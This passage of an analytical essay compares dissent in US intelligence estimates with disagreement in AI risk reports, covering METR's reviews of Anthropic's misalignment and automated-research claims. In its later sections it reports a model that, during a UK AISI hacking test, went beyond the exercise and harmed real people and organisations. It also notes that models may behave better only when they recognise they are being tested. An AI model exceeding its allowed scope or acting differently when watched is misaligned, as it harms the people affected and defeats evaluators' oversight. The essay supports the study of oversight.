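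They had other reasons too. Curlee lists 51 former officers whose security clearances Trump revoked on his first day back in office, and another 37 current and former officials whose clearances Gabbard revoked in August 2025. The administration also fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after his agency produced damage assessments that contradicted the president. The CIA retracted 19 finished papers that its director, Ratcliffe, said had failed to meet standards of objectivity. The administration presents all this as an effort to end the political misuse of intelligence. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 election assessment found real faults, but argues that finding them did not require taking away people's clearances and careers.

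*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, November 2026) quotes two former officials and a current one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. The officials did not name the subjects of those assessments, and three anonymous sources can't show how common this is. If it is common, readers should give more weight than before to a dissent that contradicts the president, and less to one that agrees with him or to silence on politically sensitive subjects.

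### Joint assessments without the CIA

An agency that takes no part in a paper can't dissent from it. According to Banco and Landay, the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, amid a feud with Gabbard's office. It still shared intelligence and worked with the Council on some reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own papers. The Council's production slowed, and five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that it had produced no assessment focused on the war in Iran.

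Gabbard's office and the CIA gave different accounts of these problems, some of which have eased. The CIA says it participates fully, and an official at the Director's office said that output was close to "historic trendlines". Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton took over in August. One intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months. But Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported on 23 November that the CIA was still reluctant to lend staff to the Council.

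A policymaker who receives a Council paper written without the CIA may not know whether the CIA agrees with it. If the CIA disagrees in a separate paper, the two sides have not had to work through a shared text to find exactly where they differ. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that the result is separate "lily pads" and that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

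### Questions to ask about a dissent

A reader can learn a good deal about a dissent without seeing any secret sources:

- What exactly does the dissenter reject? The FBI's dissent on Venezuela could not support the claim that Maduro's government directed the gang, because the FBI had accepted the opposite judgment.
- What does the dissenter know that the other agencies don't? If they have seen the same evidence, the reader needs to know why they rejected it.
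- Would the agency have taken this position anyway? Its budget, its doctrine and the wishes of its political superiors are all worth comparing with its answer.
- Can anyone check the reasons? An engineer can compare a tube with a rocket, but nobody can inspect a hunch.

Here is how some of these questions apply to five objections:

| Objection | Evidence or argument | Stake in the answer | Result |
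|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force on Bison bombers, late 1950s | Unclear from Kent's account | Wanted a large bomber fleet of its own | Wrong |
| McCone on missiles in Cuba, 1962 | An inference from the air defences | None obvious | Right |
| INR on Iraq's nuclear programme, 2002 | Technical work on the tubes, which others could check | None obvious | Right |
| Air Force on Iraq's drones, 2002 | Expertise in aircraft, and the drones' small size | If anything, a reason to exaggerate the threat | Right |
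| FBI on Venezuela, 2025 | Interviews that most agencies did not believe | Had collected the evidence itself, and its view suited the president's policy | Unsettled |

Five well-known cases can't prove that the questions work, because remembered dissents are a poor guide to dissents in general. The questions are still more useful for judging a dissent than the dissenter's reputation. The Air Force appears twice in the table, once wrong and once right, and it had a clear interest in its answer only when it was wrong.

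When an agency is silent, the reader should likewise find out whether it took part, whether it had seen the important evidence, and whether its analysts could have objected without risking their jobs. A policymaker can also ask the head of the agency what evidence would have led it to dissent. If the head can't answer, the agency's silence should add very little confidence in the estimate.

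## How readers respond when experts are reported to disagree

A policymaker who asks sensible questions about a dissent can still respond to it badly, by picking the agency whose answer he likes, deciding that no agency can be trusted, or putting off a decision he ought to make now. Researchers have studied versions of all three responses, mostly among students and the public but sometimes among insurers and security officials.

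### Experts who agree on a range and experts who conflict

Suppose someone asks two experts how likely a major hurricane is to hit a city in the next 50 years. They could answer in three ways:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on a figure | 50% | 50% |
| They agree on a range | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| They conflict | 25% | 75% |

The midpoint is 50 percent in every row, but people often prefer an agreed range to conflicting figures. If they cared only about the average, they would treat the rows alike.

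In the three studies in Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999), people generally preferred two vague but agreeing messages over two conflicting ones that carried equivalent information, even when the sources were equally believable. Participants also found conflicting sources less credible.

Smithson offers two explanations. Conflict between experts makes people suspect that a source is incompetent or dishonest. It also forces people to disagree with at least one expert, whereas they can accept a range that both experts agree on.

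Readers are sometimes right to be suspicious when experts disagree. If two experts have the same evidence and one is confident that the probability is 25 percent while the other is confident that it is 75 percent, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. Two experts who agree on a wide range may just be admitting that they don't know.

Smithson's preference result also depended on whether the possible outcome was good or bad. People clearly avoided conflict when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred experts who disagreed, perhaps because one of them still offered some hope. Intelligence estimates are mostly about bad outcomes, so officials may mind conflict less than the general finding suggests. But conflict damaged the experts' credibility equally for good and bad outcomes.

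### What insurers charged

Insurers are more like officials than students are, because they use experts' forecasts at work. For *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurers, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for homes that would each lead to $100,000 in claims if badly damaged. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly chance of damage. Either both firms said 1 percent, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or they disagreed, with one confidently saying 0.5 percent and the other just as confidently saying 2 percent.

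The table shows the average premium for a one-year contract. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Firms agree on 1% | Firms agree on a range | Firms conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged about 25 percent more for a range than for a precise figure, and 30 percent more when the firms disagreed. Some of this increase reflects higher expected claims. An insurer who averaged 0.5 and 2 percent would get 1.25 percent, and so expect 25 percent more in claims than at the precise figure of 1 percent. Cabantous and colleagues tried to adjust for this but used an expected claim of $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above expected claims still rises,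 from $632 for a precise figure to about $860 for a range and $820 for conflict. So insurers did dislike uncertainty, but less than the 25 and 30 percent increases suggest.

Conflict between the firms added only 4.5 percent to the premium for a range. That difference could easily be due to chance, and in the ordinary averages just given, premiums were lower under conflict. Insurers charged 8 percent less for fire when the firms disagreed, and the increases for floods and hurricanes were not statistically significant. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Cabantous's earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, had given clearer evidence of an aversion to conflict.

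Results may vary because researchers put the question in different ways. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between a guaranteed $5 and a gamble that could pay up to $120. The odds of the gamble came either as a range or as two conflicting figures. Other questions asked people to choose directly between a range and a conflict. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which covers both kinds of choice, reports that people treated conflict and ranges alike when each was set against a guaranteed payment, but overwhelmingly avoided conflict when they had to choose between the two.

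Officials usually read only one version of an estimate, with the dissent already in it. They do not choose between that version and one with an agreed range, so aversion to conflict may matter less to them than the direct comparisons suggest.

### Whether readers pick the view they like

White House officials used the 2002 estimate on Iraq selectively, and experiments show that ordinary readers also interpret reports of expert opinion selectively. Gustafson and Rice describe several of these experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020). In one, reports that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety increased support for vaccines among people who already supported them and reduced it among people who opposed them. In another, people read that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support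 for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.

The second experiment weakens the case for leaving out dissents to prevent selective reading, because distrustful readers can react as badly when experts are presented as united as when they are presented as divided.

Merging the agencies' views into a range does not solve the problem either, because a range doesn't show which values are most likely and readers can fill that in themselves. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people did so in line with their motives and worldviews. For example, someone who doubts that climate change is serious might read a forecast of 1 to 5 degrees of warming as "probably about 1". The effect remained after controlling for people's skill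 with numbers and general reasoning ability.

The European food safety document *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the bias weakened, and in one case disappeared, when the researchers used a graph of the likely values to make the correct reading clear. It also describes earlier work by the same team, in which fewer people thought every value in a range was equally likely when they were given a best estimate and a confidence level. Printing each side's probability beside a dissent might have a similar effect.

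Skill with numbers probably helps readers interpret evidence accurately. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to interpret tables of results on five contentious issues. People read the tables more accurately when the results suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not the results suited them. This counts against an earlier argument by some psychologists that analytical people are especially good at reasoning their way to the answer their politics favours.

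Readers may also favour whichever side sounds most certain. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people gave extra weight to sources who expressed certainty. That tendency could help a dissenter who writes forcefully, or hurt one like INR in 2002, which argued only that the evidence was inadequate.

One advantage of a named dissent over a range is that it makes deliberately selective reading easier to detect. Anyone else who has the estimate can point to the other agencies when an official quotes only the one he agrees with, but nobody can tell when he quietly assumes that the low end of a range is correct.

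### Whether readers discount all the experts

The best-known evidence for this worry is Gustafson and Rice's review of 48 papers, which report 68 experiments on a total of 38,947 people. They sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty that people read about: a numerical range or probability, an acknowledged gap in knowledge, a reminder that science can always change, or disagreement among experts or in the evidence.

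Of the kinds of uncertainty Gustafson and Rice reviewed, disagreement among experts had the worst effects on readers. They list 17 papers in which it had negative effects, and they write that it never had positive effects and that numerical ranges never had negative ones. The general pattern is clear, but their own table contains an exception to each claim. In one experiment, people who read about a dispute over electromagnetic fields came away with a higher opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. In another, a range made experts seem less competent, though also more trustworthy.

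But "negative" here means that people believed a message less, thought its source less credible or were less inclined to follow its advice. It doesn't refer to how well they understood the message, because Gustafson and Rice left out experiments that measured comprehension. In five of the 17 papers, the only negative main effect in the table is that people thought the experts were less certain, as they should after reading that experts disagree.

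Whether it is bad for readers to become less sure of a claim depends on whether experts really disagree about it. Several of the experiments dealt with vaccines or climate change, where a report of "two sides" can mislead readers into doubt by making a fringe view look like half the profession. Readers who had become less sure about Iraq's aluminium tubes after seeing the Energy Department's dissent, however, would have been closer to the truth.

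The effects are also small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled results from 43 articles. Reports of disagreement made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations. This means the average person who read about a disagreement would be less favourable than about 55 percent of those who did not, rather than 50 percent. Disagreement had no significant effect on credibility. Numerical ranges lowered attitudes by a similar amount, 0.15 standard deviations, which casts some doubt on Gustafson and Rice's view that ranges are the safer choice, though that figure is based on only three results.

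Trust in the source also seems unaffected. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust from admitting uncertainty of any kind. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no effect. However, most used invented communicators, and participants may not have cared much whether they could trust them.

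An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested whether people resent uncertainty about evidence they agree with and welcome it about evidence they disagree with. They found that the effect on trust depended on how well the evidence fitted people's beliefs. An official who hopes to hear that a threat is real may therefore think less of an agency that expresses uncertainty about it.

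The effect of disagreement also depends on whether readers expect experts to agree. Every insurer thought the two modelling firms competent when they agreed that the risk of fire was 1 percent, but only 60 percent did when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, conflict did not lower that share, which was 66 percent when the firms agreed and 69 percent when they conflicted. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect experts to agree about them. They know that hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model, and about half of them thought it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure.

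*Why do scientists disagree?* divides the explanations people give for scientific disputes into the scientists' interests or values, their competence, and the difficulty of the subject. Only the last explanation leaves the experts' reputations intact. The drafters of an estimate can help readers choose the right explanation by saying why the agencies disagree. Readers have little reason to blame either agency if the two disagree about a foreign leader's intentions because the only reports are fragmentary, but they should blame an agency that has given the wrong thickness for a centrifuge wall.

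Hiding a disagreement can lead to a greater loss of trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (October 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a government representative's message about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than the message had said. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the original message had admitted uncertainty. By this reasoning, the 2002 white paper, which left out most of the dissents on Iraq, protected the agencies' reputation for less than a year and then damaged it.

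### Whether readers delay

Gustafson and Rice cite earlier research finding that people can use uncertainty to justify not changing their behavior. They also note that disinformation campaigns about tobacco and the climate relied on presenting the science as unsettled. A policymaker who dislikes every option can likewise call for another study whenever intelligence agencies disagree.

The experiments offer only weak support for this worry. Guo and colleagues found that disagreement did not significantly affect what people intended to do. The estimated effect was as large as the one on attitudes and only just missed statistical significance, so a small effect is possible. The insurers acted by charging more, but the researchers had asked them for a price and did not let them wait. Outside the laboratory, the Senate voted to authorise war in October 2002, less than two weeks after it received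 an estimate with three dissents. Most senators had not read the estimate, so the vote shows only that a written dissent does not necessarily delay a decision.

Security officials seem to become more cautious when they see uncertainty expressed in numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals proposals for risky actions and described the chances in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more open to collecting further information. The experiment tested precision rather than disagreement, but it shows that the way analysts present uncertainty can affect officials' willingness to wait.

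Waiting is sometimes the right choice, and disagreement between experts can be a better reason to wait than uncertainty they share. Suppose a defence costs $40 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if an attack comes. Two agencies both put the chance of an attack at 50 percent, and no inquiry could improve that estimate. Building the defence would prevent $50 million of damage on average, for an average net gain of $10 million.

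Suppose one agency says 20 percent and the other 80, and each is equally likely to be right. Building at once still gains $10 million on average. If a month's inquiry could show which agency is right, the policymaker would build only if the 80 percent estimate proved right. That gains $40 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $20 million on average. The inquiry is therefore worthwhile if the month's delay costs less than $10 million.

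In 2002, for example, the CIA could have checked the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. When dissenters identify a check like this, they give a policymaker a reason to wait briefly, until the check is done. If they say only that the evidence is uncertain, the policymaker could wait indefinitely.

### How far the results apply to officials

Training does not make officials immune to ordinary errors in handling uncertainty. In *The world is more uncertain than you think* (2025), Friedman studied about 2,000 national security officials and found that they were overconfident, as the public is, and more so than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. According to the Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025), his data cover more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Overconfident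 readers need a dissent more than cautious ones do, but they may also be quicker to dismiss it.

Intelligence analysts also misread the terms they use at work. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, compared 41 analysts with people outside the profession. Both groups confused likelihood with confidence, so a lower confidence level changed how probable they thought an event was. But fewer analysts gave contradictory numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" (about a quarter, compared with more than half of the non-analysts).

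Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) report more encouraging evidence in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. They split confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. In an experiment with national security professionals, each part separately influenced how they judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people without national security experience could consistently tell the three apart when making their own forecasts. So officials can use information about the spread of opinion without confusing it with poor evidence, at least when someone presents the two separately.

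An official reading a real estimate also knows more about the experts who disagree than the people in most experiments do. Cabantous and colleagues used two similar modelling firms so that insurers would have no reason to trust one over the other. The official can see that the objection to a judgment about centrifuges comes from the Energy Department, and he can call the department to ask about it. That should make him less likely to dismiss both sides, but he can also favour an agency out of loyalty or ignore one that has annoyed him before.

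An official also has less time than a volunteer in a laboratory. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, applies a theory of memory and risk to intelligence and argues that decision-makers need a paper's bottom-line meaning because they often lack the specialist knowledge to interpret its details. If so, an official who reads a 300-word dissent may remember only that "the agencies are split" or that "one agency objected". Those two summaries could come from the same page and lead to different decisions, so the first sentence of a dissent probably matters more than the rest.

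None of these experiments tested how officials respond to the same estimate with and without an agency's dissent. A researcher could do that fairly cheaply by writing three versions of one estimate: one with a named agency's dissent, one with an agreed range, and one with no sign of disagreement. Each official would read one version, recommend an action, and a week later describe what they remembered of the agencies' views. The researcher could then compare recommendations across the versions to see whether the dissent led officials to delay, and use their recollections to check whether they had understood it.

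## How reports on AI risk record disagreement now

The International AI Safety Report, which scientists write for governments, is the closest thing to a national intelligence estimate on AI risk. It grew out of a summit the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the report. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024, a first edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

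### Who owns the International AI Safety Report

The Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, according to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). He leads a writing team of more than 30 people, who jointly had full discretion over the content. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave "technical feedback only", as it did for the November update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). So governments can comment on a draft, but the writers don't need their approval.

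As Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio is in much the same position as Walter Bedell Smith, who told the agency heads in 1950 that their role was to advise him. But an estimate is issued as the Director's own judgment, while the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Bengio therefore answers for a text he may partly disagree with, as McCone did when the September 1962 estimate on Cuba went out in his name. Readers can tell from the disclaimer that he may disagree, but not which passages he would have written differently.

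The report's procedures allow for dissent, according to the UK government's summary, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024). Under these procedures, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and everyone should try to reach consensus. If differences remain, "dissenting views can be noted in the report". US agencies have a stronger right, because an agency head can insist on a dissent, which by custom he wrote himself. The summary mentions no such power for an expert or a country, so Bengio and his writers presumably decide whether to include a dissent.

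The International AI Safety Report has described disagreement without naming the people who disagree. Its first edition states that some experts think humans losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and some think the chance is modest but worth attention because the harm would be so severe. It does not state how many experts hold each view.

In the summary of the second edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This is a short analysis of alternatives, which the writers can present together without each having to believe in any particular outcome.

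The front matter names the contributors, and some of them are known to disagree. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within about 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. They also include Arvind Narayanan, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on that essay, was in the writing group. Readers who recognise these names can guess that contributors argued over the draft, but can't tell whether Hinton or Narayanan objected to any of it, or to which passages.

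The United States does not appear in the list of countries that nominated panel members, although American companies make the most capable models. Readers shouldn't take its absence as agreement, just as they shouldn't assume the CIA agrees with a National Intelligence Council paper written without it.

### The UN panel and the climate panel's rule

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Although the report lists each member with a country, the member from France does not speak for the French government, so France has no seat from which to enter a reservation.

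The title presents the assessment as the work of the whole panel. Readers will assume that every member accepts a passage unless the panel marks an objection there.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a more definite rule. Delegates from its member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work* require them to try to reach consensus. If they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences over science belong in the scientific document, and those over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting.

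Under the IPCC's "upon request" wording, the objector decides whether the disagreement goes on record, a choice the AI report's "can" does not guarantee. Separating science from policy would also have helped with Roger Hilsman's 1962 dissent on Laos. If he objected because the estimate no longer suited the president's policy, as Kent claimed, his objection belonged in the minutes. But a government that can hold up approval of a sentence, as the IPCC allows, can also bargain for a vaguer one. Kent would have recognised this problem, which Bengio's writers avoid because they don't need anyone else's agreement.

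### What US intelligence has published

US intelligence agencies don't appear to have published a national intelligence estimate on AI risk. Most estimates are secret, so an unpublished one may exist. In public, the agencies have written about AI mainly in the Director's annual threat assessment for Congress, which largely treats it as something that foreign governments and criminals use or compete over. The National Intelligence Council also discussed AI in *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range outlook from 2021.

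National intelligence estimates are poorly suited to AI risk because they deal with events abroad. The agencies could assess Chinese AI laboratories, but an estimate would not normally cover an American company's models. For those models, an outside evaluator is the closest equivalent to a second agency.

### How an evaluator can agree for different reasons

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from its models and invites outsiders to review them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one signed by two of its own employees and the other written by METR,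 a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models.

By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was building its case on misalignment from numbered claims. Anthropic judged it unlikely that its models had strong covert capabilities (the ability to act undetected), and very unlikely that they had severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere and had gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, although the models being assessed were Claude models.

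In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their dissent was from Anthropic's reasoning, like the Energy Department's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

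The difference matters because Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models. Good training and monitoring could keep the risk low as the models improve. But if the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each improvement weakens the case that it is low. A policymaker who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the two may soon disagree.

Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They could find faults in Anthropic's argument but had no separate evidence about the models, so METR's agreement was not independent evidence that the risk was low.

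In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) dissented even more clearly from the reasons for a conclusion it accepted. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

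METR's judgment had better support here than the Energy Department's did in 2002, when the department relied on reports that other agencies distrusted. METR explained which evidence had persuaded it, so readers could judge that evidence themselves.

METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as first submitted and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. When an objection succeeds during the coordination of an intelligence estimate, the final estimate usually doesn't show it, as happened when INR's objection helped keep the uranium claim out of the 2002 key judgments. METR's original review kept the objections on record even if Anthropic later fixed every fault.

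### Disagreement over a threshold

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer to disputing a conclusion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research.

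The public version of the August report called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

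The public white paper similarly dropped "we judge" from the 2002 estimate's judgments. In both cases, the public read a firmer judgment than the hedged original. But the white paper mostly made the threat look greater, while Anthropic's wording made the speed-up look smaller. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

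METR's staff were also divided. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Brinsa notes that this was the view of "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment. Readers can't tell from "most" what the others thought. The estimate on Iraq used the same word for agencies that accepted the nuclear judgment on conflicting grounds.

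Sometimes the two sides publish separately. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic analysed these runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside an independent report.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might have improved the models' behaviour, or the models might have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Someone who reads only one of the two documents could miss this question, which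 is the most important one about the incident.

### The terms on which evaluators publish

Companies often control part of what an evaluator may publish, and the terms changed repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In September METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the document that Anthropic issued with the model. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access close to an employee's. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

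| Work | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|
| METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final wording |
| METR's review on misalignment, October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
| METR's review on automated research, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Work by METR staff inside Anthropic, announced in October | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
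| Work by OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but a run of published reviews with no redactions can't show how often a company with a veto blocks one, because the public sees only the reviews it lets through. An evaluator may also soften a draft in advance, as Kent softened estimates to avoid further dissents.

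METR's disclosures about the effect of redactions are more useful to readers. In November it had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and discussed what the public version left out. The 2002 white paper gave readers no such notice of what had been cut.

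Even with disclosure, readers can't check the finding. In METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found especially informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis. She points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

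Her argument is strongest where experts disagree about methods, because readers then need the evidence to choose between them. Anthropic's reason for secrecy could still be sound for a technique that a competitor would copy. It is less convincing for a result such as "roughly two", because a competitor would learn very little from it.

Delays can do harm even if the company cuts nothing, because a review published after a government has decided how to respond to a new model can't inform that decision.

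### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel able to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

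The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce the rule partly because the concern is unwelcome. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, what the policy said about it, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

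Whatever OpenAI's motives, its remaining staff saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved an outside evaluator. Intelligence analysts were in a similar position in 2025 after Gabbard removed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council. If OpenAI's safety staff now raise no objection to a risk report, their silence is weaker evidence of agreement than it would have been in September.

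AI company employees have still spoken out in groups. In August, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Signing with a thousand others is safer for an employee than objecting alone. But the letter was a general warning, so it doesn't show which judgments in their companies' risk reports the signers would reject.

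### One survey and its headline figure

The letter appears in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April and July for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. When asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher.

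DiMolfetta (2026) reported that result under the headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. The headline is accurate. By coincidence, 87 percent is also the share of respondents who had worked for the US government. If everyone answered the question, 97 people gave a figure of at least 10 percent, and at most 14 of them had never worked for the government, so at least 83 were current or former officials.

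But "at least 10 percent" puts someone who answered 10 in the same group as someone who answered 95. The median answer was 33 percent, but about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 15 percent or less, and about a quarter put it at 75 percent or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the answers clustered at both extremes, in which case few respondents held a view near the median.

The headline also doesn't explain what losing control would mean, so readers could easily imagine something worse than the respondents did. Only one respondent in four gave a 10 percent or greater chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, although that allows much more time than ten years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62 percent of them put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or more and the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. They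 must have been thinking of something people could survive and perhaps reverse, such as a system that escapes control for a while.

The survey report's foreword leaves out a detail that its summary includes. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The summary gives the figure as 61 percent of those who answered both relevant questions. That is a majority of all 111 respondents only if about 92 or more answered both.

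Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to record disagreement by sorting the written answers into areas of consensus and disagreement and printing some quotations without names. They kept individual answers confidential, which probably made serving officials more candid. It also means a policymaker can see that some respondents answered 15 percent and others 75 percent, but can't call either group to ask why.

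## Should reports on AI risk carry attributed dissents?

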